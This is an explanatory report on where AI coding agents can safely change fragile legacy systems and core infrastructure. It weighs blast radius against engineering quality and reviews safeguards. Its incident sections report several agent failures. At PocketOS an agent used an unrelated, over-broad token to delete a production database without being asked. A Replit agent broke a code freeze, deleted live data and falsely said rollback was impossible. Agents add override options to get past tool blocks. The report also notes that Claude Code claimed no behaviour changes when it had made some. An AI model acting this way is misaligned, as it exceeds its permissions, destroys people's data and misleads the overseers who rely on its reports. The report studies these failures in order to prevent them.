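# Where AI agents may safely change fragile legacy systems and core infrastructure

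## What makes a system safe or unsafe for an agent to change

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in several steps, such as editing files, running commands or calling a cloud provider's interface. Companies now use agents on software that already runs their business. Some of this software is legacy systems, which are still in use but hard to change because their tests, their documentation or the people who understood them are missing. Some is core infrastructure, on which many other systems depend, such as databases, networking, payments, identity (which establishes who a user is and what they may do) and the deployment systems that put new software into service. Much of it is ad hoc components, the scripts, spreadsheets, integrations and small services that somebody built for an immediate need, without systematic tests or release controls.

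One view is that agents should work on the fragile, improvised parts of a system and stay out of its core. Breaking a script that one office uses disrupts only that office, while breaking the login system stops everyone from working. In Anthropic's *Vibe coding in prod*, a 2025 conference talk, the researcher Erik Schluntz recommended using agents for "leaf nodes", the parts of a program on which nothing else depends, and wanted engineers to keep a deep understanding of everything underneath.

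The opposite view is that agents can be trusted more in the core. A serious payments team has a large set of tests, gives each change to a few users first and can undo it in minutes. An office script has none of this, and a mistake in it can go unnoticed for weeks. The main argument for this view comes from the programmer Simon Willison's *Vibe engineering* (2025), which says that agents do very well on a project with a robust test suite, but that without one an agent may report that something works when it has tested nothing. Willison does not conclude that agents belong in the core, which would follow only if the core is where the good tests are.

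People who would keep agents at the edge are thinking about blast radius, which is how many users, systems and records a faulty change can harm. Those who would let agents change the core are thinking about engineering quality, meaning the tests, documentation and release controls that catch and reverse mistakes. A system's blast radius can be large or small whether or not it is well engineered.

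| | Small blast radius | Large blast radius |
|---|---|---|
| **Well engineered** | A meeting-room booking tool with full tests and a one-command release | A card-payments service with tests, staged releases and a rehearsed way back |
| **Badly engineered** | A spreadsheet macro that prints one department's weekly rota | A fifteen-year-old overnight script that copies customer records into billing, tax and reporting, whose author left long ago |

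The booking tool is an easy case whether people sort systems by appearance or by importance, and a mistake in the macro would at least do little harm. The two camps disagree about the payments service. The overnight script is the dangerous case because both camps can misjudge it. People who sort by appearance will group it with the other old scripts and let an agent change it, while people who sort by importance will call it core and may assume it has the controls that core systems are supposed to have.

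In *Which Code Is Allowed to Be Understood by Nobody*, the developer James Phoenix (2026) describes how code that a team wrote as scaffolding can gain paying customers without changing, so it stops being disposable without any decision or event to mark the change. He recommends listing every subsystem that produces value on a schedule and asking which of them nobody has understood in six months.

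A team can also check what a change could affect before making it. *Changing code you do not fully understand*, a set of UT Austin lecture slides, describes a fault in the rules that rebuild course slides after an edit. A text search showed that 12 programs depended on the same shared component. The obvious repair would have fixed one of them and left the other 11 producing out-of-date slides. But such a search finds only dependents in the same codebase, so it would miss the tax department that reads the overnight script's output file from another machine.

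### One change, from edit to rollback

Suppose an agent is asked to change how a payments service rounds amounts when it converts currencies. It begins by editing a private copy of the code. Under least privilege, a person or program gets only the permissions its task needs, and this task doesn't need access to the live payments database. *AI in SRE*, a paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on Google's use of agents in live systems, rules out agents that work under their developers' standing credentials, because a single errant prompt could then bring down servers worldwide.

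Every test relies on a test oracle, which is a way to determine whether a program's output is right. For rounding, the oracle might be a table of amounts that the finance team calculated by hand. Legacy systems rarely come with such a table, so engineers write characterization tests, which record what the existing system does so that they can detect unintended changes in behaviour. Because these tests record old bugs as well as features, a person still has to judge which of the two the agent has changed. A team replacing a whole program can also do a parallel run, in which the old and new systems process the same inputs and the team compares their outputs before the new one takes over.

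The agent then opens a pull request, a proposed code change submitted for checks and review before anyone merges it into the shared code. Pull requests are one part of change control, the rules and mechanisms that determine who may make a change, what must be checked first and how the change goes out. Change control can also cover servers and networks if the company practises infrastructure as code, which means describing them, along with databases and permissions, in files that a tool such as Terraform turns into real resources. A reviewer can then read a change to a network much as they would a change to a program, but one edited line in such a file may delete a live database.

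No test environment matches live traffic exactly, so careful teams use canary releases, which give a change to a small share of machines or users first and widen it only if measurements stay normal. In an example from *Canarying Releases*, a chapter in Google's workbook on running large services, a faulty version that fails 20% of its requests but receives only 5% of traffic causes 1% of all requests to fail. Canary releases slow deployment. According to the software company Graphite, a typical Amazon pipeline waits at least one hour after deploying to the first machine and at least 12 hours after the first wave of regions. It can also wait for a minimum number of requests, so that a lack of errors during low traffic isn't mistaken for evidence that the change works.

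If errors climb, the team rolls the system back to the version that ran before the change. A rollback can often be done within minutes, but it doesn't restore deleted data or reverse completed payments, so customers whom the faulty version overcharged will need refunds. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, also recommends feature flags, which are switches that turn off a new function without removing its code.

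Changes to ad hoc components usually skip this whole sequence. Somebody edits the live copy, the next run is the first test, and every user gets the new version at once. Core systems are in the same position when people bypass the controls, and AWS's *REL08-BP05 Deploy changes with automation* lists manual changes and emergency workflows that skip steps among the practices to avoid.

At CloudKitchens, a company that runs kitchens for restaurant deliveries, core systems do have better controls. Dauginis and Chen report in *Deployment Confidence in Era of AI Coding* that over 80% of all the company's service releases go through a canary, rising to over 95% for services in the critical path. These figures are one company's account of itself, and they cover only services, not the spreadsheets and overnight scripts.

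### The expected harm of one change

A small formula puts the two properties on one scale. The expected harm of a change, E, is

E = p × m × (e × R × T + L)

where

- p is the chance that the change contains a fault,
- m is the chance that the checks before release miss it,
- e is the share of users exposed,
- R is the harm per hour if everyone is exposed,
- T is the number of hours until the system works again,
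- L is the loss that no repair can recover.

Engineering quality shows up mostly in m, e and T, and blast radius in R and L. The formula resembles other ways of assessing risk. Matt Brown, in *Know thy enemy*, explains that Google engineers rank risks to a customer's service by adding the time to detect a failure to the time to repair it, then multiplying the total by the number of such failures in a year and by the percentage of users affected. Programmer DD, in *When Should You Trust AI-Generated Code?*, a summary of an article from the programmer Martin Fowler's website, asks developers to weigh the probability of an error, its impact, and how easy it would be to detect.

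The numbers below are invented, and L is zero throughout.

| Change | p | m | e | R | T | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untested invoice script | 0.10 | 0.8 | 1 | $500 | 48 hours | $1,920 |
| Payments service, a 1% canary catches the fault | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | $1 million | 15 minutes | $6.25 |
| Payments service, everyone exposed | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | $1 million | 4 hours | $10,000 |

An hour of payments failure costs 2,000 times as much as an hour of invoice failure. Yet with a working canary the payments change carries about one three-hundredth of the expected harm. Take the canary away and it carries five times as much. So on these figures the people who trust the core are right, on the condition that the canary works, and the condition is demanding. If the canary lets one fault in ten through to everybody, expected harm rises from $6.25 to about $1,006. At one in five it is about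 $2,005, and the payments service has become the worse place to send the agent. (How small a fault a canary can detect depends on how much traffic it receives.)

If the overnight script that copies customer records has the same p, m, e and T as the invoice script, and an R of $50,000 an hour (also invented), its expected harm is $192,000 per change, far above anything in the table. A moderately important script can therefore be the riskiest thing in the company, even if it matters less than payments, when nothing catches its faults.

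With the payments service's p and m, an irrecoverable loss (L) of $10 million adds $25,000 to the expected harm of every change that could cause it, 4,000 times the $6.25 in the table. A canary reduces L when losses build up user by user, as with wrong charges, but not when a single command wipes a database that all users share. Agents deleted production databases in the PocketOS and Replit incidents.

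The formula treats each change as a separate event, but an agent may make the same edit, with the same mistake, in many places. Suppose it edits 200 copies of the invoice script. If the faults are independent, about 16 copies break, and the staff repair them one after another. If all the copies share one fault, there is a 92% chance that nothing breaks and an 8% chance that all 200 break on the same night. The average is the same, but 200 simultaneous failures would overwhelm the staff, and T would grow. To guard against this kind of event, one of AWS's most important rules for its own deployments is to avoid changing several availability zones (separate groups of data centres within a region) at the same time.

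Multiplying p by m also assumes that the checks are equally likely to catch every fault, including the ones that agents tend to make. That assumption becomes less reliable as agents take over the checking. InfoQ's *AWS Expands DevOps Agent with AI-Powered Release Management* (2026) describes a preview in which an AWS agent assesses code changes and tests software on its own before release. A model that misread a requirement while writing a change could well misread it again while testing the change, which would make m much higher for the faults that agents tend to make.

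E measures the expected harm from one change, so yearly harm also depends on the number of changes. Papapanagiotou and colleagues mention organisations that aim for up to a fourfold increase in productivity from AI coding tools. Four times as many changes at the same E would cause four times the yearly harm. The inputs to E are also uncertain. Brown warns that such estimates usually rest on intuition and advises getting them right only to within a factor of ten. An error of that size in R or T would not eliminate the gap between $1,920 and $6.25, but one in the canary's miss rate would.

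### Rules that practitioners use

Developers who work with agents daily have their own rules for where to let them work freely. Most of these rules depend on whether anyone will understand the code afterwards, which the formula leaves out.

In *Hand-Roll the Core*, Phoenix advises developers to delegate the edge of a system freely and to write the core by hand. Training data include enormous numbers of web request handlers and form validators, so an agent writes these much as he would. The data don't include his own workflow logic, and there an agent produces code that runs but has the structure of an average program. He can also patch core code he wrote himself in about thirty minutes, whereas he has to read an agent's code afresh every time. To decide what to delegate, he asks how well the training data cover the pattern, how often he will need to patch the code, and how much of the system's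 correctness depends on it. If he does delegate core code, he first writes out the data types, events and permitted transitions, and leaves the agent to fill in the branches. In the formula's terms, he expects both p and T to be higher for core code that an agent wrote.

He uses "core" to mean the business logic specific to one company, not core infrastructure. He considers database schemas and the code that checks logins safe to delegate because those patterns are common, but a fault in the login code can lock out every user. His advice covers which code an agent is likely to write well and which code a person will need to know well, but not what happens when the code fails. His evidence is his experience on his own projects.

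Anthropic's leaf-node rule has a similar basis. Schluntz argued that nobody can yet measure technical debt, the extra work that badly structured code creates later, without reading the code, so the debt should be confined to leaf nodes, the parts that nobody will build on. His main example was a 22,000-line change, largely written by Anthropic's model Claude, to the company's production code for reinforcement learning. Most of the change was in leaf nodes, but the team also spent days on requirements, had people review the parts that others would extend, ran long stress tests and designed the system so that a person could verify its inputs and outputs. The code ran offline, which removed most of the security concerns. The example supports testing as much as it supports the leaf-node rule. Schluntz expected the boundary to move towards the core as models improved.

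In *Speed limits, GenAI coding agents and Autobahns*, the software architect Chris Richardson (2026) sets a limit for each module on how fast a team should let an agent generate and deploy code. He wants to prevent what he calls cognitive debt, the gap between what a system does and what its team knows it does. A company's distinctive business logic gets a low limit, 25 mph in his analogy. Agents can usually move fast on adapters and glue code, and on loosely coupled code with fast local tests, because changes stay contained and the tests catch mistakes. Tightly coupled code that is hard to test gets a low limit "regardless of anything else". This rule contradicts the advice to give agents the fragile parts, because a tangled, untested script gets the lowest limit even if its purpose is minor. Richardson considers blast radius only for the application as a whole, so it is easy to overlook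 one dangerous module in an application of modest importance.

Phoenix later proposed using the code's intended lifetime instead. He argues that no one needs to understand code that will be gone next quarter, and that a team can decide lifetime once per subsystem but has to assess blast radius for every change. This test works for maintenance cost but not for accidents, since a script meant to run once can still delete a database.

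Rules that rely on tests have their own weakness, because people have to keep testing and reviewing. In *Vibe coding and agentic engineering are getting closer than I'd like*, Willison (2026) describes the disturbing realisation that careless and careful ways of using agents have begun to converge in his own work. He had published a list of the careful habits only seven months earlier, so a team should not assume that its m will stay at the last estimate.

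Another family of rules sorts the agent's actions instead of the code. tianpan.co's *The Coding Agent Autonomy Curve*, a 2026 essay, has seven tiers:

- Reading files and running tests in a sealed-off environment need no approval.
- Edits to a private branch go ahead unless somebody objects.
- A pull request gets ordinary review.
- Merging into the shared code needs a person's explicit consent to a plan that includes the rollback command.
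- For production deployments, database migrations and changes that reach every machine at once, the agent only prepares the action. A person triggers it, and the agent never holds the production credential at the moment of execution.

The essay adds that an agent should not act faster than the team can recover. If an agent can merge in 30 seconds and undoing the merge takes 45 minutes, the team should build in a delay. It also recommends that every high-tier action have a matching rollback that the team tests regularly. The scheme is a proposal, and the essay includes no measurements from teams that adopted it.

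Larger organisations have similar rules. According to the summary in *OpenAI Agent Design Patterns*, OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* rates each tool as low, medium or high risk by reversibility, access level and financial impact, and has the agent pause before a high-risk step such as a large refund. At Google, Papapanagiotou and colleagues require every system that agents can operate to offer a dry run, which predicts an action's outcome and blast radius before anything changes. They also start agents at levels where a person approves each action.

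Sorting by action covers a case that the rules about code miss. The weekly rota macro has no distinctive business logic and no dependents, so Phoenix and Schluntz would both allow an agent to repair it. If that agent also holds a password for the production database, the tiers would still require a person to trigger any command that deletes records there, whichever file the agent was editing.

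## PocketOS and Replit: deleted production databases

In April 2026 an AI agent working on a minor task found a password for a live database and deleted the database. It belonged to PocketOS, which makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, described the deletion a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. Railway, which hosted the database, gave its account within the week in Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The two accounts agree on most of the sequence of events. Neither Anthropic nor Cursor, which makes the code editor the agent ran in, had commented when Tom's Hardware published *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), so the public record comes from the customer and the host, who each had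 a reputation to protect.

### The PocketOS deletion

On Friday 24 April the agent, which ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 model, was doing a routine task in PocketOS's staging environment, a copy of the system for trying out changes. It ran into a credential that did not match and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, set out to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which Railway keeps a customer's data.

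To delete a volume, the agent needed an API token, a password that programs send with their commands to a service. It found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it also permitted every other operation on the account, including deleting volumes. Crane writes that he did not know this and would never have stored the token if he had.

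The agent then sent Railway a single request containing the token, the name of the delete operation and the ID of a volume. Railway's API carried it out immediately, without requiring confirmation. The volume held the production database, which was gone nine seconds later.

According to Crane, Railway kept the volume's backups on the volume itself, and its documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. The newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. Customers who had joined in the previous three months lost their accounts, although the payment company Stripe was still billing them.

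Railway recovered the data, though more than 30 hours after the deletion its staff still could not tell Crane whether this was possible. He announced the recovery on Sunday. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company*, a report for ABC News, quotes Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, as saying that the restoration took 30 minutes once they were in contact, so most of the outage was spent trying to reach someone who could restore the data. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps "disaster backups" of all customers' data at another site, whether or not a customer has set up backups, and says PocketOS got everything back. The delete request had made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, which may be why they seemed lost.

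PocketOS could not have counted on this. Eleven days earlier, another customer had used the same API operation to delete the wrong one of two volumes and asked Railway to recover the production data (antjanlaban (2026), in *Postgres volume lost*). A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery period covered only deletions made in the web dashboard. The thread does not mention an AI agent. If the disaster backups cover all customers, as Abdelwahab writes, that customer's data may also have been recoverable, in which case Railway's support staff either did not know this or did not offer to recover it.

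Railway then announced in *Changelog #0288* (2026), dated 1 May, that API deletions of volumes would also become permanent only after 48 hours. The delay was in effect in August, when a customer was told in the support thread *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) that even staff could not shorten it.

### Replit and the code freeze

Nine months before the PocketOS deletion, an agent on Replit deleted a live database belonging to Jason Lemkin, founder of the business-software community SaaStr. Replit is a service that builds and hosts applications from instructions in plain English. Fortune (2025) reported that the deletion wiped out data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It happened during what Lemkin called a "code and action freeze", when nothing was supposed to change. By SaaStr's own count, Lemkin had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters, but it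 kept changing code.

SaaStr's team had assumed that the development version and the live application used separate databases, but they shared one. When some queries came back empty, the agent ran a command that it identified as "db:push" in a message reproduced in 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer*. Such commands change a database's tables to match a description in the code. Will Madden (2026), who works for Prisma, a maker of such database tools, writes in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that developers are meant to use these commands only during development, because they delete any data that no longer fits the description.

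The agent also wrote that nobody could undo the deletion, and Lemkin believed it. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. The feature worked when Lemkin tried it. Replit began separating development and production databases automatically, according to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, and its documentation now says that every published application gets its own production database.

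In July 2026, a newer model, Claude Opus 5, made a less obvious mistake. According to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026), a developer had given the agent access to the live database of a personal project and left it to repair the database's structure. The agent used Prisma to compare two versions of that structure. For this kind of work, older versions of Prisma need a disposable "shadow" database, which they erase at the start of every run without asking. The agent entered the live database's address as the shadow database's, and Prisma deleted all 22 tables. The developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content.

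### What each safeguard would have stopped

Least privilege would have stopped the PocketOS agent, because Railway would have refused to delete the volume if the token had allowed only changes to domains. Crane and Abdelwahab disagree about whether PocketOS could have had such a token. Crane writes that every Railway token has full power over the account. Abdelwahab replies that customers could already limit a token to one workspace, project or environment, though he concedes that Railway's token page did not make the choice obvious.

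Even the narrower token might not have helped. The limits Abdelwahab lists for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, while Crane was also asking for limits on what it can do. If the domains belonged to the live service, a token for managing them had to work in production, and nothing in Abdelwahab's description suggests that it could not have deleted a volume there. Railway does offer finer permissions to outside applications that act for a user. PocketOS could more easily have kept the token out of any file the agent could read. In the Opus 5 case, the developer had deliberately given the agent production access, so applying least privilege was entirely up to him.

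With separate environments, the Replit agent's command would have emptied a development database, and Lemkin would have lost only some test data. PocketOS already had a staging environment and the agent was working in it, but the token it picked up also worked in production, so the agent could make changes there too. The shadow database was also supposed to be separate from the live one, but that depended on the address in one setting, which the agent got wrong. In both cases the live database would have been safe if the agent had never held a credential that worked on it.

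Crane wants vendors to require confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, and suggests typing the volume's name, a text message or an email. Typing the name would not have stopped the agent at PocketOS, which had already supplied the volume's ID and could have supplied its name just as well. A message to Crane's phone probably would have, because he would have wondered why a task in staging needed to delete a volume. But confirmation works only if the person can see what is about to happen. Someone asked to approve the Prisma command would have seen a request to compare two structures, with only an address to indicate the danger. And antjanlaban, who meant to delete a volume but chose the wrong one, might well have confirmed the choice. Requiring confirmation would also hold up automated deployment scripts, which rely on the API to act without waiting for anyone.

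Delayed deletion doesn't depend on anyone spotting the mistake in advance. With the 48-hour delay that Railway's dashboard already had, the PocketOS database would still have gone offline, but Crane could have cancelled the deletion that afternoon. Railway now emails the customer a restoration link when it queues a deletion, as a reply in meirelon's thread *Detached volumes can't be deleted* explains. (The customer there had seen the volume still listed, concluded that the deletion had failed and kept repeating it.)

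A 48-hour delay before deletion becomes permanent may be too short to cover a weekend. PocketOS lost its database on a Friday afternoon, and 48 hours later was Sunday afternoon. Car-rental firms noticed within a day because they work on Saturdays. An office that closes for the weekend could lose its data permanently before anyone returned, unless somebody read the email. Replit's delay is seven days for a production database that a user removes.

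Railway's delay also covers only the deletion of a whole volume. A similar delay would not have applied in the Replit and Opus 5 cases, where the agents emptied the database's tables but left the database in place. Recovering the data in such cases requires an earlier copy, such as the one Replit's rollback feature restored, or software that can undo an agent's individual actions, which researchers are developing.

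Backups have to be out of reach of whatever destroys the original data. A copy on the same volume can help if someone corrupts a table, but not if someone deletes the volume. An agent using Terraform at DataTalks.Club, an online teaching community, likewise deleted a database together with its snapshots. Storing the copy at another site isn't enough if the same token can delete it there. Railway now delays the deletion of backups as well as volumes.

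A team also has to practice restoring its data. If PocketOS had tried in March to rebuild its service without the original volume, it would have found that its newest usable copy was already months old. It might also have learned whom to contact at Railway. When the database was deleted, finding that out took much longer than the repair.

### Instructions and confessions

Both Lemkin and Crane had given their agents written instructions against this kind of action. Lemkin's was very clear. The rule that Crane's agent quoted afterwards was narrower. It prohibited destructive commands in git, the program that stores a project's code history, unless the user asked for them. Read literally, it didn't cover deleting a Railway volume, which is not a git command. Written rules often have gaps like this because the people who write them can list only the dangers they have thought of. A permission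 system can instead block everything that nobody has expressly allowed.

An instruction is part of the text a model receives, and it makes some actions less likely. An access control is a check in a separate program that refuses a forbidden request no matter what the model produces. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a freeze in each session (an invented figure), there is a 63% chance that it breaks the freeze at least once over 1,000 sessions. If its credential can only read the database, it cannot use that credential to delete anything, provided the check works. Instructions are still worth writing, but a team shouldn't rely on them to protect data it cannot replace.

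Warnings inside tools have much the same weakness. Madden says that when a database tool blocks a dangerous command, its error message often includes the option that overrides the block. An agent trying to make the command succeed will then add that option. Madden has an interest in the argument because he is promoting a new version of Prisma that has no command for wiping a database. But he admits that no tool can stop a program that has the database's password from connecting directly and running any command.

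After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent listed the rules it had broken and said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane calls this reply a confession and treats it as testimony, but it is weak evidence of what caused the deletion. The model generated the reply from the text it was given, which included the log of its commands, its rules and a question from an angry user. A different model given the same text would probably have written something similar. The explanation about staging may be correct, but the reply doesn't establish it. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent "deleted our production database"* advised readers to be wary of details that came from the chatbot.

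The other confessions give more reason for doubt. The Replit agent attributed its action to panic and called it a "catastrophic error in judgment". An agent in another case used the same phrase in a reply that a user posted to Cursor's forum under the title *Agent decides (again) to wipe entire DB*. The shared wording looks more like a stock apology than two separate memories of a decision. The Replit agent also said wrongly that rollback was impossible, which was the one claim Lemkin could easily test.

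Traces left in the database are better evidence. Wisp's *How to Forensically Investigate a Database Wipe* reconstructs a deletion in which every part of the database that Prisma managed was empty and a part it did not manage was untouched. A command to delete the whole database would have emptied both, so the cause had to be one of Prisma's own commands. The next step was to search the code for the setting that had pointed Prisma at the live database. This kind of investigation identifies the command and the access that made it possible, both of which a team can change, though it doesn't reveal why a model chose the command.

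### A small firm with a lot to lose

People who want to limit agents to small systems could point out that the PocketOS deletion harmed only one company and its customers, so the harm per hour (R in the expected-harm formula) was modest.

T was more than 30 hours, and until Sunday it looked as though L, the permanent loss, would be three months of reservations and customer accounts. Some of the rental firms ran their whole business on this system. The firms had not chosen to use an agent and had no way of knowing that one could reach their records. PocketOS was small in that its failure left most of the world unaffected, but it had no recent backup that it could restore itself. A larger company might have had one, as well as someone to call at its hosting provider.

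The task also looked safe by most of the rules developers use, because it was routine and took place in staging. But the token in an unrelated file determined how much damage the agent could do.

The case is also a problem for the opposite view. Railway is core infrastructure for the companies it hosts, and deletion through its dashboard required confirmation and took effect after a delay. An older route through its API had neither safeguard, and the agent used that route. A team that had judged Railway by its dashboard would have thought deletion was reversible. Still, Railway's offsite copies saved PocketOS, so Railway's engineering eventually made up for a weakness that was partly its own.

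### Why these cases give no failure rate

These incidents don't show how often agents delete databases. Crane's post drew more than 6.8 million views, but people rarely post about an agent that fixed a credential and stopped. The deletion at DataTalks.Club and the incident involving Amazon's coding agent Kiro are also known because someone thought them worth reporting. Calculating a rate would require the number of sessions in which an agent had access to a live database and did no damage, and no public source provides that number.

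Cyera, which sells protection against data loss and exposure, has collected 188 cases of agent failure. Its business gives it a reason to collect widely and to describe the cases as alarming. The catalogue is useful for learning what kinds of failure occur, but much less useful for judging how common they are, because 188 failures would be a serious problem in a million sessions and a remarkable safety record in ten billion. It is also hard to tell from the catalogue whether failures are becoming more common, since the number of people using agents is growing too.

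Incident collections without a commercial motive also have problems. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), dated 27 April, describes the loss of all backups, but Railway had kept copies elsewhere and restored the data from them. The AI Incident Database files three reports under the Opus 5 case, but one is the developer's own post and the other two retell it, so all three rely on one person's account. One of the retellings dates the event to early August, which can't be right because Madden wrote about it on 30 July.

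Such collections also cannot show whether agents are worse than people, because they leave out accidents that don't involve AI, however many there may be. The customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April made the same API call and lost production data, apparently without an agent's help. That case is in a support forum and would not qualify for a list of AI incidents.

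## Does AI break messy code more often than clean code?

Researchers can calculate a failure rate from an experiment, but not from a collection of incidents, because in an experiment they know how many edits they asked for. Recent experiments have tested whether p in the expected-harm formula, the chance that a change contains a fault, is higher in badly written code. If it is much higher, a team has a reason to keep agents out of its messiest systems, even the unimportant ones.

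*Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (Borg, Tornhill and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of this question. In the study, AI models were asked to refactor short Python programs. Refactoring means restructuring code without changing what it does, so any change in behaviour is a fault, which makes faults easy to count.

### How the experiment worked

Borg and colleagues sorted the programs by CodeHealth, a score that the company CodeScene sells as part of its analysis software. The software rates each file from 1 to 10 based on the number and severity of its "code smells", patterns that make code hard for people to follow. The 25 smells for Python include deeply nested conditions, functions with too many possible paths and functions that take too many inputs. CodeScene calls a file healthy at 9 or above, and the researchers called everything below 9 unhealthy.

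The programs came from a public collection of solutions to programming competitions. The researchers kept Python solutions of 60 to 120 lines that passed their competition's tests, removed near-duplicates, and sampled 5,000, half healthy and half unhealthy. They required every program to have at least one code smell, so they compared slightly messy code with messier code.

The researchers gave each model the same brief instruction to refactor the program "for maintainability and clean code". They then ran the competition's tests and counted the edit as broken if any test failed.

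This invented function, much shorter than the programs in the experiment, has the kind of nesting that lowers a CodeHealth score:

```python
def delivery_fee(total, member, express):
    if total > 50:
        if member:
            return 0
        if express:
            return 8
    else:
        if express:
            return 12
    return 5
```

A model asked to tidy it might produce this:

```python
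def delivery_fee(total, member, express):
    if member:
        return 0
    if express:
        return 8 if total > 50 else 12
    return 5
```

The new version is easier to read, but members now get free delivery on every order instead of only those over 50. A test with a member's order of 30 would catch the mistake, but tests that use only large orders for members would still pass.

### The results

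Five of the models were fairly small ones from 2025 that anyone can download and run. The researchers also tested Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, both on its own and in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. To save money, they used only 1,000 of the programs for these two setups.

| Model | Healthy programs that still passed | Unhealthy programs that still passed | Relative risk of breaking (95% interval) |
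|---|---|---|---|
| Granite | 46.5% | 37.2% | 0.85 (0.81–0.89) |
| Gemma | 55.7% | 40.6% | 0.75 (0.71–0.79) |
| GLM | 60.1% | 50.0% | 0.80 (0.75–0.85) |
| gpt-oss | 64.1% | 53.0% | 0.76 (0.71–0.82) |
| Qwen | 80.7% | 72.2% | 0.69 (0.63–0.77) |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 86.8% | 84.0% | 0.83 (0.61–1.12) |
| Claude Code | 96.2% | 94.8% | 0.73 (0.41–1.31) |

Relative risk here is the share of healthy programs a model broke divided by the share of unhealthy ones it broke. Qwen broke 19.3% of the healthy programs and 27.8% of the unhealthy ones, a relative risk of 0.69, so it was about 31% less likely to break a healthy program. A relative risk of 1 would mean no difference. The intervals for the five smaller models all lie below 1, but those for Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Code include 1, so their differences are not statistically significant.

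Claude Code broke 19 of 499 healthy programs and 26 of 501 unhealthy ones. Its relative risk of 0.73 is close to Gemma's, but there were too few failures to tell whether messy code has a large proportional effect on Claude Code or none. Reliably detecting a gap this size would take about 3,500 programs in each group. In absolute terms, the gap is much smaller than Gemma's. Keeping to healthy code would prevent about 14 breakages per thousand programs with Claude Code and about 150 with Gemma.

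Claude Code's failure rate was also low partly because its edits were cautious. Most of them renamed variables, reordered the opening lines or tidied the spacing, and in more than 60% of the programs that still passed, the CodeHealth score did not change. Among unhealthy programs, Sonnet 4.5 on its own improved 347 and broke 80, while Claude Code improved 124 and broke 26. Both broke about one program for every four or five they improved, so the agent looks safer largely because it attempted less. The researchers had switched off its command line, so it could not run the programs it was editing, as an agent usually can. Claude Code still reported "zero functionality changes" in its summaries, including for batches in which it had changed functionality.

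### From competition puzzles to business systems

People write competition programs quickly, to solve one puzzle, and rarely return to them. Each program in the experiment was a single file with no database and no other software depending on it. The experiment also included too few programs scoring below 7 to show how models handle really bad code. Borg and colleagues advise companies to expect no quick gains in "the hairiest of old legacy parts", which may be right but goes beyond their data. Two of the four authors work for CodeScene and so have an interest in the score looking useful, although the team has published its materials for others to check.

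Even within the experiment, CodeHealth was poor at predicting which edits would fail. The researchers tried to predict failures from the score, the program's length and how predictable the code was to each model. Given one broken edit and one sound edit, their predictions would identify the broken one about 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. CodeHealth was the most useful of the three inputs. A team can therefore expect somewhat more failures across a thousand messy files, but the score is little help in predicting whether an edit to any one of them will fail.

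Two newer experiments used real software projects. In *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?*, Trivedi and Schmitt (2026) built six pairs of codebases that behaved the same but differed in tidiness. They had agents create three pairs by adding duplicated logic and dead code to clean codebases, and the other three by cleaning up codebases that had become messy over the years. Claude Code, running the newer Sonnet 4.6, then did 33 programming tasks ten times on each version. Its code passed 91.3% of the hidden tests on the clean versions and 92.1% on the messy ones.

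Both authors work for SonarSource, which sells tools for finding messy code, so their finding that messy code did not affect correctness goes against their commercial interest. They did find that on clean code the agent used 7 to 8% less text and went back 34% less often to files it had already edited. It may have reached the same pass rate on messy code by rechecking its work more. But the authors chose the tasks themselves. They also left a weaker model, Haiku 4.5, out of the results because it failed too often, so the experiment cannot show whether weaker models have more trouble with messy codebases, as they did with Borg's programs.

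Patel, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Is Agent Code Less Maintainable Than Human Code?*, raise a doubt about the scores. They took human-written functions, had agents write replacements from scratch, and kept only replacements that passed the same tests. An agent then had to fix a bug or add a feature, starting once from the human version and once from the agent's. In 12 of 16 combinations of model and task collection, agents succeeded less often when they started from agent-written code. The largest drop in success rate was from 45.2% to 32.0%.

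Standard measures of complexity and length mostly failed to explain the difference. The best clues were small changes in how the code checked its inputs and handled errors. For instance, a replacement function might accept an empty customer number that the original rejected. Such a function can look clean and pass every existing test, yet still cause the next change to fail. A team that relied on a code cleanliness score would wrongly consider it safe for agents to change.

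### What messy code costs to review

Companies increasingly use agents to review code as well as write it, and pay for them by the token, a unit of text a few characters long. In *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of reviewing 465 agent-written pull requests from 246 open-source projects. They pre-registered the study, filing their hypothesis and planned analysis before seeing the results. For each of three models, four agents reviewed every pull request and a fifth tried to fix the problems they found.

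Each point of CodeHealth was associated with 3.5 to 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. Reviewing and fixing a typical healthy pull request, with a score of 9.7, cost 22 to 35% less than reviewing and fixing an equally large one with a score of 2.8. The reviewers wrote about as many comments on healthy code as on unhealthy code, so each comment on unhealthy code cost the company more.

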